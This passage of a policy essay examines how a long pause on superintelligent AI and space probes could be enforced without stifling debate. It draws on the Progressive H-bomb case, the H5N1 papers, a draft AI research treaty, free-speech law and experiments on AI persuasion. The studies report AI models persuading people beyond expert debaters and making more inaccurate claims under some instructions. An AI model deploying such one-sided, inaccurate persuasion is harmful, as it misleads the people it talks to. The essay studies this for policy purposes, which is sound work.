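| Kind of statement | Example | Use to a defector | Use to the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral argument | Humanity has no right to leave the galaxies empty | Almost none | Essential |
| Evidence about risk | A test in which a small AI improved its own design | Sometimes considerable | Essential |
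| Working instructions | The code that trained that AI | Large | Usually small |

The risk of making violations easier is no reason to limit moral argument, and banning instructions does fairly little harm to debate. Evidence is harder to handle, because citizens can learn from a test result that the danger has grown, but a defector can learn from the same result where to look. Other scientists may also be unable to check the result without the instructions.

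A rule against publishing instructions must also apply to everyone. *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (Sunstein, 2024) distinguishes restrictions based on viewpoint, restrictions on a subject whatever the speaker's view, and restrictions that ignore content. A ban on publishing training methods is the second kind. It would become a viewpoint restriction if officials let supporters of the pause publish details that made an AI look dangerous but stopped critics from publishing similar details that made it look safe.

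Trying to suppress an idea can also draw attention to it. An adversary who notices the effort may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Since 1946, the US Atomic Energy Act has restricted all data about the design or manufacture of nuclear weapons unless officials release it, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. Scher and colleagues cite this "born secret" rule as a precedent for their draft, though they acknowledge that nobody has settled whether it is constitutional.

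The best chance to settle it came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. In February the magazine sent a copy to the Department of Energy to check its technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant portion was secret and offered to help rewrite the article so that the rest could be published. The magazine refused, and the government went to court.

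Both sides claimed to be protecting the public. Morland said ordinary citizens needed the information to form opinions about nuclear weapons. His editor, Erwin Knoll, said the article would show that the country's security lay in open debate rather than in an ineffective system of secrecy. The government replied that much of the material had never been public and that the danger came from combining certain concepts for the first time.

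Judge Robert Warren sided with the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, since it takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized nation build one faster by sparing it approaches that don't work. He noted that in the late 1930s French physicists had overlooked a basic feature of the chain reaction in their equation, and no nuclear physicist saw the mistake for about a year. He found no plausible reason why the public needed construction details to debate nuclear policy.

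Warren then reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe a right, but that people can repeal bad laws and correct judges' errors. Wrongly letting it publish might lead to nuclear annihilation. Citing this "disparity of risk", he granted the injunction, which was the first of its kind in American history as far as he knew.

The earlier example of option value gives a rough estimate of this disparity. Suppose that the debate reaches the right answer with probability 0.8, the pause holds with probability 0.9, and a defector's act is a disaster worth −20. A publication that makes the pause one percentage point less likely to hold must then make the debate about 1.7 percentage points more accurate to be worthwhile. A moral argument easily meets this standard because it barely reduces security, but a bomb design probably doesn't.

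Warren's reasoning is weaker when applied to a long pause because it depends on people being able to undo censorship later. An enforcer that hid evidence of its own failures might never be corrected, which would make the wrongful secrecy irreversible too. Warren also did not address how Morland's technical details served as evidence. Morland and Knoll were arguing that official secrecy did not work, and the best proof was that a freelance writer had worked out the secret. Without the details, readers would have had to take that on trust.

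Researchers helping the defence found government reports on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, but Warren still refused to lift the injunction after a closed hearing in June on the motion covered by his *Memorandum and Order*. Other newspapers then published the secret information. The government gave up, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) only dismissed the appeal. The lawsuit delayed the article by six months, but it also signalled to foreign weapons programmes that the article was worth reading. No state is publicly known to have used it to build a hydrogen bomb, though a state that had done so would be unlikely to announce it.

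### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, but it very rarely spread between people. Supporters said the work would help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in the wild. Critics feared that somebody would copy the work or that the virus would escape from a laboratory.

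The US government had funded the research and asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers before publication. In December 2011 the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions but omit the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Scientists and health officials with a good reason to see those details were to get them separately, but nobody managed to set up a system for deciding who qualified and keeping the material safe once it crossed borders.

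On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced that they would stop experiments of this kind for 60 days so that governments and the public could discuss them. Many people believed that Fouchier had made a virus that was both highly contagious and as deadly as the original. He did not explain publicly until the end of February that the ferrets that caught it through the air had not died, so people had argued about the danger for two months without one of the most important facts about it.

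A meeting of 22 experts at the World Health Organization had favoured full publication after a delay. The American board met again in late March, behind closed doors, to consider revised versions. This time it voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. One of the dissenters, Michael Osterholm, complained to officials that the organisers had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce that outcome. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper abroad, and granted it in April. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

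The moratorium lasted a year instead of the planned 60 days. It had no inspectors or agreed penalties, yet nobody is known to have broken it. The field was small enough for its members to watch one another, and they depended on public funders who could cut them off. In January 2013 the researchers declared that work could resume in countries that had settled their safety rules. The episode is good evidence that a small profession can stop voluntarily, but poor evidence about open debate. Flu scientists started the pause, supplied most of the expert advice during it and announced its end.

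### Research limits in a draft AI agreement

Scher and colleagues propose controls that could last for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. Their draft restricts research that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. The restrictions cover more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train a model across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains unrestricted.

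Officials would divide the restricted work into controlled research, which governments monitor, and prohibited research, which they must stop. Governments must not "assist, encourage, or share" prohibited research, such as by teaching or publishing it. Each country would punish violations and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could immediately change which research is restricted. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

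These rules would be hard to enforce by monitoring hardware alone. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind two well-known models needed fewer than eight H100s to develop, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. He therefore considers ways to monitor the research itself. Scientists in sensitive fields might register their plans in advance and submit results for review before publication, perhaps to an automatic classifier. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and the resulting stigma would cut frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. He also warns that bad actors could use some of these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

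The obvious objection is that banning the publication of a method means banning speech. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that this research would undermine every other limit. If training kept getting cheaper, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and governments would have to monitor people's homes, which might be impossible and would in any case be wrong. Scher and colleagues add that a sudden breakthrough, or an approach to AI that needs far less computing, could arrive with little warning. Their reply is strong because the alternative to limiting some publications is much wider surveillance, but it depends on the limit working. If a secret project could make the same discoveries, the public would lose the papers and might still face the surveillance.

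Another objection is that governments would use the rules to entrench themselves. The draft answers that an uncontrolled race is more likely to end in tyranny, because whoever controlled a superintelligence might gain unrivalled power. It suggests narrow authority, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that one more banned technology would be "a drop in the bucket" beside everything else states regulate, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. The comparison with nuclear treaties is not quite fair to the objectors, because those treaties mostly restrict weapons, materials and assistance and leave physicists free to publish a great deal, whereas the draft would restrict teaching and publication.

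A nervous government could read the word "encourage" to cover an essay urging scientists to resume the work, even though the draft's examples concern practical help and the duty falls on governments. Drafters could prevent this by adding a sentence that protects any argument containing no restricted method.

### When the case for the pause is secret

Suppose officials test AI systems every year to see whether the pause is still needed, but keep the results secret. Citizens can argue about what humanity should value, but they have to accept the officials' word on whether the danger remains. Nobody is punished for speaking, but the debate is no longer open, because neither critics nor supporters of the officials can show whether they are right.

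The MIRI draft comes close to this. Its technical body may test models to decide whether to change the limits on training, chips and research, and may give governments a summary of the results. It may give them or the public detailed information only if its head judges that this "may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction". *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the book's website, has the same rule.

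On a plain reading, this test favours the release of bad news. A result showing that systems are more dangerous than people thought could justify tighter rules and so reduce the chance of extinction. A result showing that a restriction has become unnecessary would seldom pass. If eight of ten tests were reassuring and officials released just the other two, the public would see only alarming results, though each was accurate. This could happen without the people running the tests lying or even being aware of any bias.

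Scher and colleagues notice the tension between secrecy and public reporting, but answer that confidentiality rules have not stopped the IAEA from publishing regular, detailed reports. This is somewhat reassuring, but the IAEA can report that plutonium is missing without explaining how to make a bomb, whereas a report that a small model can do what once took a large one may itself give violators a useful hint.

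### What each remedy leaves hidden

Suppose that thirty years into a pause, a laboratory finds strong evidence that people could safely control one kind of banned AI. Its report contains both this evidence and a training method that would cut the necessary computation to a tenth. Opponents of the ban want the evidence, but the enforcer does not want to publish the method.

Under graded access, everyone could read a summary of the report, qualified scientists could study the test results, and a few people with security clearance could see the method. The last group would have to stay small. If each reader has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the method in a year, 50 readers have about a 5 per cent chance of at least one leak, but 1,000 readers have a 63 per cent chance. Scientists outside the group could judge the results but not reproduce them, and the public could not tell whether officials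 had withheld material to protect security or to protect themselves. The bird flu case also suggests that governments should build such a system before they need it.

The enforcer could bring its opponents into the smallest group. Warren offered something like this in 1979. Each side would nominate two senior weapons scientists and two media representatives. The court would choose two scientists and two media representatives from the nominees and add a lawyer or retired judge as chair. All five would need clearance and would report within ten days. The parties did not take up the offer. In a long pause, if reviewers who wanted to end the ban and reviewers who wanted to keep it all confirmed the results, outsiders would have good reason to believe them. If the reviewers split, outsiders would know there was a dispute but couldn't tell who had the better reasons, because neither side could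 explain them. The enforcer must not choose the critics itself, or it could refuse clearance to the ones it feared.

Publishing conclusions without methods reaches far more people and needs no clearances. Everyone could discuss what it would mean if this kind of AI were safe. But an error is most likely to lie in how the laboratory ran its tests, which readers couldn't see. The conclusion may also be dangerous by itself, since a defector would learn from it that there is a method that needs fewer resources.

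Automatic declassification would open the whole file on a set date unless officials could justify keeping it closed. Citizens would not have to argue for release, and people who expect publication may be more honest in the meantime. The United States opens many classified records after 25 years but exempts restricted nuclear data, because an old bomb design still works. A pause would probably need similar exemptions for methods, so the rule would mainly open minutes, votes and test results. Even those could come too late for reviews of the pause, because the MIRI draft has a review conference every three years and eight would pass before a 25-year rule opened the first file.

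A critic could also ask a court to order earlier release. A judge can demand the full report, hear both sides in private and order officials to release whatever they cannot justify withholding. But Warren had to weigh conflicting affidavits from distinguished experts, and he declined to appoint more experts because he thought they would only add more opinions. A judge who hears secret evidence must also leave some of it out of the written judgment, so the public cannot check the reasoning. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement for Fouchier's paper in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015. Neither that case nor *The Progressive*'s settled when a government may stop a scientific publication. Only states can use the MIRI draft's dispute procedure, so a researcher with a complaint would have to rely on national courts or persuade a government to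 take it up.

An enforcer could use all of these remedies on the same report. It would publish the conclusions and test results immediately, let each camp nominate reviewers for the training method, release the record of their discussions after a few years, and let a judge hear complaints about any step. The method would still be hidden from almost everyone, along with any mistake in it that all the reviewers missed.

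## Dissent, organised opposition and manipulation

Most opponents of a pause will say that it is a mistake or that somebody should break it, but will have no dangerous method to publish. The enforcer will have to decide when such talk becomes part of a violation.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that anyone should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state could justly punish someone for shouting it to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house. Many people at the time hated corn dealers because they seemed to profit from hunger. Such a crowd is ready to act, and nobody has time to answer the speaker before it does. During a long pause, a newspaper column urging humanity to launch its probes tomorrow would be an opinion, but reading it over the radio to the crew of a finished launcher could be instigation.

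Mill also argues that people may act on an opinion as if it were true only if everyone else is completely free to contradict it. An enforcer acts, by force if necessary, on the opinion that irreversible action should wait. By Mill's argument, it may do so only while anyone is free to try to prove that opinion wrong.

In On Liberty, John Stuart Mill considers the argument that governments have to act on their best judgement when they raise taxes or go to war, and so may also ban doctrines they are sure are harmful. He answers that an opinion deserves trust if it has survived every attempt to refute it, but not if the law protects it from refutation. The enforcer could not avoid this objection by saying that it bans criticism of the pause for being dangerous, whether or not the criticism is false. People can also disagree about whether an opinion is dangerous, and they need the same freedom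 to settle that.

Mill trusts discussion because people can correct their mistakes afterwards, but they could not correct a launch. His argument therefore supports protecting people who call for a launch, but gives the enforcer no reason to wait and see whether anybody follows their advice.

### Opponents who refuse to argue

In a footnote to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper described a paradox of tolerance, in which the intolerant destroy a society that tolerates them without limit, and tolerance with it. He thought suppressing intolerant philosophies would be unwise while argument and public opinion could keep them in check. But he claimed the right to suppress them, because their followers might refuse to listen to argument and answer it "by the use of their fists or pistols".

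In *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk argues that people who quote this footnote to justify censorship leave out Popper's reservations. He thinks the state should act against people who use or threaten violence, but leave those who merely hold offensive views to public criticism. This rule is sensible but probably narrower than Popper's, since the footnote also says that any movement preaching intolerance places itself outside the law.

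Violence is a poor test of which opposition to restrict during a long pause, because a group could launch its probes without hurting anybody. The launch would still force an end to the debate, since no later argument could bring the probes back. Popper's description of people who refuse to let argument decide fits this group better than Mounk's category of the violent.

In 1937 Karl Loewenstein, a German lawyer who had fled to the United States, named the case for suppression "militant democracy". He argued that fascists were using democratic freedoms to win the power to abolish them. He thought democracies had to defend themselves with laws against private armies, political uniforms and subversive parties, even if this meant restricting basic rights for a time.

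People who favour silencing extremists early usually cite the Weimar Republic, the German democracy that fell to the Nazis. But Mounk points out that its constitution allowed a good deal of censorship in practice. Several German states barred Hitler from speaking in public during the 1920s, but he served only about nine months of a five-year sentence for his armed coup attempt in 1923. The republic's record supports punishing violence firmly more than it supports early censorship.

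### Two legal tests

American and German courts have answered Popper's question differently. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) concerned a Ku Klux Klan leader who had invited a television reporter to film a rally. The film showed twelve hooded figures, some armed, burning a cross. The speaker said "revengeance" might be necessary if the government kept suppressing the white race. Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating crime or violence as a means of political reform, fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to between one and ten years in prison.

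The court reversed the conviction and held that a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to producing "imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. Teaching that violence is morally right is different from preparing a group to commit it. The National Constitution Center, an American educational body, calls the court's test one of the most speech-protective in the world.

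Germany's constitution allows the Federal Constitutional Court to ban a party that seeks to undermine or abolish the free democratic order. In 2013 the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, asked the court to ban the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD). The court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) found that the party was working systematically towards an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people. The court still refused the ban, because it saw no specific and weighty signs that the party could succeed. The NPD had won 1.3 per cent of the vote in the 2013 federal election and held no seats in the federal or state parliaments.

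When Germany's Federal Constitutional Court banned the Communist Party in 1956, it held that a party could be banned even if it had no hope of success. The court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), a summary of its later ruling, explains that the test now requires at least a possibility of success but no specific danger. German judges could therefore act against an organisation still years from power, which the American test would not allow. They left threats and violence by individual NPD supporters to the police and the criminal courts.

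The judgment also limits how the state may collect its evidence. Officials may not keep informants in a party's leadership while they try to ban it, or rely mainly on material that informants helped to write. An earlier case against the NPD collapsed in 2003 over such informants. An enforcer of a long pause would need the same restriction. Otherwise, its agents inside a movement could propose a launch, and the enforcer could then ban the movement for planning one.

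A test based on prospects protects a party only while it is unlikely to succeed. If judges applied it to everyone who wanted to end the pause, a movement would become illegal just as it was about to win the argument. Judges would therefore have to define the order they protect as the freedom to argue and the agreed procedure for ending the pause. They could then ban a party that meant to launch as soon as it governed one country, but not one that used the agreed procedure, however popular it became.

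### From an essay to a launcher

Suppose a movement wants to send self-replicating probes to other galaxies. One member writes an essay against the pause. Others form a political party, set up a fund to pay for a later launch, and finally start building the launcher.

| Step | Under the American test | Under the German test |
|---|---|---|
| An essay says the pause is a mistake and somebody should break it | Protected, because it calls for nothing immediate | Protected, because the court bans organisations and not views |
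| A party campaigns to end the pause by the agreed procedure | Protected | Protected, if the procedure is part of the order that judges defend |
| A party promises to launch once it governs one country | Protected until it urges a launch that is about to happen | A ban becomes possible once the party works systematically and might succeed |
| A fund collects money for a later launch | Appeals are mostly protected, but the law may restrict the payments | Evidence of preparation, and of a better chance of success |
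| Engineers build the launcher | Conduct, which ordinary law can stop | Ordinary law can stop it, and the party behind it risks a ban |

The hardest case is the party's fund, if the money is reserved for a launch only after the pause has lawfully ended. Such a fund breaks no rule, but it shortens the breakout time of anyone who later seizes the money. If the enforcer froze the account, it might also shut down the party's campaign. One compromise would be to let the party spend its campaign money freely, while trustees from both camps held the launch money separately until the pause was over.

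Both countries protect money less than speech. In 2010 the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving foreign terrorist groups "material support", which includes training and expert advice for peaceful purposes, but people could still praise the groups independently. After the NPD case, Germany changed its constitution to let its constitutional court cut off a hostile party's public funding without banning the party. The court did this in 2024 to the NPD, which had changed its name.

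The German test would also become stricter as the forbidden act became cheaper. The NPD needed millions of voters to get what it wanted, but a movement that wants to launch probes needs only a launcher, which a single large company might eventually be able to afford. A small sect with six thousand members and a rich backer would then have a real chance of success, so it could be banned under the same test that left the NPD legal.

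How much speech an enforcer can tolerate depends mainly on the breakout time. If the launcher takes ten years to build, and the enforcer needs one year to discover the work and another to stop it, the enforcer can ignore every essay, party and fund and still have eight years to spare. Justice Louis Brandeis argued similarly in a 1927 opinion that if there is time to expose a falsehood through discussion, the remedy is more speech.

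Suppose the forbidden act is a training run that takes 100 days, on chips the developer already owns. If the enforcer needs 90 days to detect the run and another 60 to stop it, it will be 50 days too late. To stop it in time, the enforcer would have to pick up signs of the plan at least 50 days before the run began, when the only visible signs might be recruitment, fundraising and talk. Under the American test, it could not yet punish anyone for the talk. A frightened court might stretch the word "imminent" to cover several months, and the test would then protect much less speech.

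The enforcer would do better to improve its inspections. If it could detect the run in 30 days, it would need only 90 days in all and could leave debate unrestricted. It could also put special duties on the few people who operate the machines, much as armies restrict the political activity of serving soldiers. An operator might have to report any request to start a forbidden run, while everyone else remained free to argue for starting one.

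### Persuasion as argument and as contest

A movement could obey all these rules and still win by deceiving people. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill proposes that during the long reflection society should discourage "lying, bullshitting, and brainwashing", especially by people in power. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes this passage and asks how complete the list of banned techniques is meant to be. It argues that outright lies do less damage in universities than subtler habits, such as rerunning an analysis until it gives the answer the researcher wanted, which a ban on lying would not cover.

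Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that persuasion is part of both deliberation and competition. People have to talk to settle conflicts, learn from others' experience and hear the best case for views they reject, but in the same conversations they can leave out inconvenient facts or play on each other's fears. The possibility of manipulation also gives each side a reason to become cleverer faster than its opponents, which may push it to rely on AI it does not fully trust. Christiano sees no clean solution and notes that any rule will favour somebody. For instance, a limit on advertising hurts people with money but few volunteers.

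### How well AI persuades

AI makes the problem more pressing because it can argue with millions of people at once. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain, covering 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

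Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point. The most effective of eight strategies was to give the person plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also increased persuasion by training a second model to score at least a dozen possible replies at each turn and choose the one predicted to be most persuasive. With this method, a small free model that some people could run on a laptop was as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time.

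More persuasive models were often less accurate. When the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62 per cent of its factual claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. But the false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. A model told to make things up was no more convincing than one using the ordinary information strategy. Persuaders might therefore lose little influence by being honest.

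Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The people included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, received about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. After the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, it still beat them by 4.1 points.

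The AI lost its lead when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' pace and length, and did only as well as the coached debaters. Without those limits, it answered in under a second with nearly 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The limits also reduced its checkable claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation. This suggests that its advantage came from the amount of information it delivered, although the experiment does not show why making more claims is more persuasive.

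Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Mill expected open discussion to expose errors, but in these conversations only one side had much to say. Besides open discussion, a long pause would need opponents who could reply to the same audience.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. One conversation is therefore unlikely to change what someone believes for life. But a campaign could reach people in the week before a vote, and a pause lasting decades leaves time for thousands of conversations, though nobody has tested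 whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

Both sets of experiments used paid volunteers who typed to a stranger. Outside a study, many people would end the chat after the second message. The 2026 experiments also did not include friends, doctors or priests, who may persuade people in ways that a stranger cannot.

### Who decides what counts as manipulation

The mildest remedy is to require a machine persuader to disclose that it is a machine and who is paying for it. This would restrict no argument, and it would let journalists see which groups were buying influence. But it may not protect the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was human, so their results don't show whether disclosure would help, but they cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

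A limit on speed and length looks more promising, since it removed the AI's advantage in the experiment. An official could apply it with a clock and a word count, without judging who was right. It would still leave a machine as persuasive as a coached debater. At 14 minutes a conversation, a debater could hold about 34 in an eight-hour day, while an AI company could run a million at once, so a useful limit would also have to cover the number of conversations. The limit would also deprive people of information, and small groups that cannot afford professional campaigns would lose a cheap advocate. Because a small model can be made so persuasive, officials could fully enforce the limit only by inspecting private computers and messages, though they could more easily apply it to large companies and registered campaigns.

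Officials might instead require persuaders to tell the truth. This could work for plain matters of fact, such as how many chips a country has declared. But much of the debate in a long pause would be about what is good, which fact-checking can't settle. The enforcer would also have its own interests to protect in many disputes about facts, such as whether a banned kind of AI is still dangerous.

Christiano raises the possibility that people could deliberate in separate groups and compare their conclusions later. If three groups each have a 70 per cent chance of reaching the right answer and think independently, the majority will be right 78 per cent of the time. If one skilled persuader leads all three to the same conclusion, the chance stays at 70 per cent. Separation therefore makes agreement better evidence, but it also stops the groups from learning from one another and gives each group's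 leaders more control over what its members hear. Christiano also worries that a group might turn hostile while apart, so that the others could not trust it when they met again. Members would at least need the right to leave and to read what outsiders had concluded.

Every rule against manipulation gives power to whoever defines manipulation. An enforcer could classify its own warnings about extinction as public information and its critics' appeals to freedom as emotional manipulation. Mill's objection to banning harmful opinions also applies, because people can disagree about whether a technique is manipulative just as they can about whether a claim is true. Definitions based on form, such as secret funding or a set number of messages, leave officials less room for abuse than a ban on anything that "bypasses reason".

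AI companies could bias the debate without breaking any of these rules. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if both sides had equal access to the best systems, developers could favour one side by choosing which positions their models will argue for. In MacAskill's version of the long reflection, artificial agents offer moral arguments to everyone, so whoever trained those agents would have this power over the whole debate.

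The best part of MacAskill's proposal is that the rules should be strictest for people in power. The rules of a pause could forbid the enforcer to use automated persuasion to defend itself, while letting its critics use it within the general limits. They could also require developers to let outsiders test their models by asking each one to argue for the pause and then against it. If a model made 37 checkable claims for the pause and 12 against, anyone could see the imbalance without deciding who was right. A developer could still pass this test by having its model make equal numbers of claims but only weak ones for one side, so the testers would have to include people who knew that side's best arguments.

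## Whether people keep an open mind while action is frozen

Rules can stop an enforcer from silencing its critics and may stop a rich faction from deceiving everyone else, but they cannot make people curious. A society that never punished dissenters might still spend a thousand years repeating its founders' beliefs. Its debate could then become so inaccurate that waiting is no longer better than acting. Several critics of the long reflection think this is likely, because they expect people who cannot act on a large scale to get worse at thinking.

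### Ideas that nothing tests

A writer who uses the name Larks makes the fullest version of this argument in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*. In the past, a tribe with foolish beliefs eventually failed at hunting, and a kingdom that misjudged its neighbours lost wars. A firm that misjudges its customers still loses money. Such failures helped correct errors even when nobody had found an argument against them. If a pause removed war, expansion and growth, people would still choose among competing ideas, but an idea could spread because it was fun to believe, flattered believers or shamed everyone else. Larks thinks universities already have this problem more than businesses do, because professors depend on the good opinion of their peers, but offers no data for the comparison.

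Wars and markets mostly test beliefs about facts, but a long reflection would be about values. Larks answers that practical work trains people to follow a chain of logic and consider new arguments, habits that moral philosophers also need.

A lack of growth could also make debate less honest. Suppose two groups each have an income of 50. At 2 per cent growth, their total doubles in about 35 years, so one can rise to 120 while the other rises to 80. Without growth, one group can reach 60 only if the other falls to 40. Larks expects people in that position to put their effort into politics instead of production. They would first decide that they deserved resources, then use moral arguments to claim them.

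Christiano shares part of this worry. He would prefer to let competition continue while keeping it from shaping what people come to value, an approach he calls decoupling. But he finds it a little frightening to lose competition as a check on belief. He imagines a community that reasons so badly that it keeps getting the facts wrong. Normally it would lose ground to others, but if its resources didn't depend on how well it reasoned, it could keep them and spend them on something nobody really liked. He still favours decoupling on balance, because competition is not a reliable safeguard.

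Competition is an especially poor check on moral beliefs because it rewards whatever wins. In 1860 slave plantations in the American South supplied most of the cotton that British mills used. Their owners succeeded easily in the market, and that success gave them no reason to think slavery was wrong. Competition also rewards propaganda, since a country at war needs its people to hate the enemy whether or not the enemy deserves it.

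Larks's argument also applies mainly to a broad pause. Larks admits that the long reflection might not prohibit economic growth, and Hanson concedes that people might manage to slow change in a few areas for a limited time. If the pause forbade only probes, messages to extraterrestrials and uncorrectable AI, badly run firms would still fail and badly designed bridges would still collapse. But growth at modern rates could not continue through most of a 10,000-year pause, so the contest over fixed resources that Larks fears would still begin eventually.

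### Japan's closed centuries

Larks mentions one historical example, Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who restricted foreign contact from the 1630s to the 1850s. As far as Larks knows, Japan did not use its isolation to produce any great advance.

Historians describe a less isolated and more inventive Japan. Ronald Toby, in *State and Diplomacy in Early Modern Japan* (1984), showed that the shoguns kept up diplomacy with Korea and the Ryukyu Islands, while Chinese and Dutch merchants traded at Nagasaki. Seki Takakazu developed a theory of determinants, a basic tool of algebra, by 1683, about ten years before Leibniz described them in Europe. In 1804 the surgeon Hanaoka Seishū removed a breast tumour under general anaesthesia, four decades before surgeons in Boston demonstrated ether. Susan Hanley and Kozo Yamamura argued in 1977 that living standards rose even while the population hardly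 grew.

Larks is right that Japan fell far behind in industry and weapons, as its rulers discovered when American warships arrived in 1853. But its record on open debate suggests a different cause from the one Larks proposes. In 1792 the government confiscated the printing blocks of Hayashi Shihei, who had warned that the coast was open to attack, and confined him to his brother's house. In 1839 it punished two scholars, Watanabe Kazan and Takano Chōei, for criticising its policy of driving foreign ships away. In the mid-eighteenth century the physician Andō Shōeki wrote a manuscript fiercely criticising the whole class system, but hardly anyone read it until a scholar found it around 1899.

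Japan produced critics of its isolation and its social order, but the government punished some of them and others reached almost no readers. One country's history isn't enough to determine how much of this was due to censorship and how much to isolation or slow growth. Still, the example is better evidence against combining a pause with censorship than against a pause itself.

### People born into the pause

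Hanson expects that during a long pause people would get used to a static world of discussion about values, and that many would come to see it as proper and even ideal. In a pause of 10,000 years with a steady population and lives of 80 years, more than 99 per cent of participants would be born after it began. They would not have chosen the pause, and few would ever live outside it.

Stocker suggests that if Aristotle defended slavery because his society depended on it, philosophers in a long reflection might just as blindly defend whatever their own society depended on. He imagines that humanity reaches the reflection by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI minds, and asks whether philosophers who owed their leisure to this would admit that the minds had mattered. He also doubts that removing outside pressures would improve philosophy. Thucydides wanted his history of the Peloponnesian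 War to last for all time, but he could write it only because he lived through the war.

People sometimes turn against an institution that enriches their country. Britain was the largest slave-trading nation in the late eighteenth century, yet campaigners persuaded Parliament to ban the trade in 1807. They had help from people the trade had harmed, such as Olaudah Equiano, a former slave whose autobiography sold widely. Some possible victims of a long pause could not give such evidence, because if it is a mistake to leave the galaxies empty, the main losers are people who will never be born.

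In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor argues that many people devote themselves to a moral cause out of desperation about the state of the world. In an ideal place for reflection, where somebody has already dealt with poverty and abuse or put them on hold, people would be less likely to build their identity around fighting such evils, so they might end up with different values. Gloor doesn't claim these values would be worse. He also thinks a lack of competition might lead either to more careful reflection or to more extreme views that nobody could live by in ordinary circumstances. His point about identity applies less to a pause on a few acts, since people could still see plenty of suffering and try to end it.

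### Dissent that stays private

People can also doubt the pause without anyone else noticing. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misrepresenting your preferences in public because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that this misleads everyone else. Each person who hides a doubt makes the next doubter feel more alone, so an opinion that most people privately reject can still seem unanimous. This can happen without surveillance, since people may fear only their neighbours' disapproval.

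Suppose all ten people in a village privately think the pause is a mistake. The first will say so whatever the others do, the second will speak once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on. Soon all ten have spoken. Now suppose the second person is slightly more timid and needs to hear two others first. The first still speaks, but nobody follows. A visitor would count ten opponents in the first case and one in the second, though the villagers' private opinions are the same in both.

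Support for a long pause could therefore look solid for generations and then vanish within weeks. Kuran used this mechanism to explain the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe. He cited a survey that asked East Germans, about four months after the Berlin Wall fell, whether a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution. Only 5 per cent said they had, another 18 per cent said they had expected it to take longer, and 76 per cent said it had surprised them completely. The survey fits his account but does not prove it, because the Soviet Union had also stopped propping up the East German government, and few people could have predicted that either.

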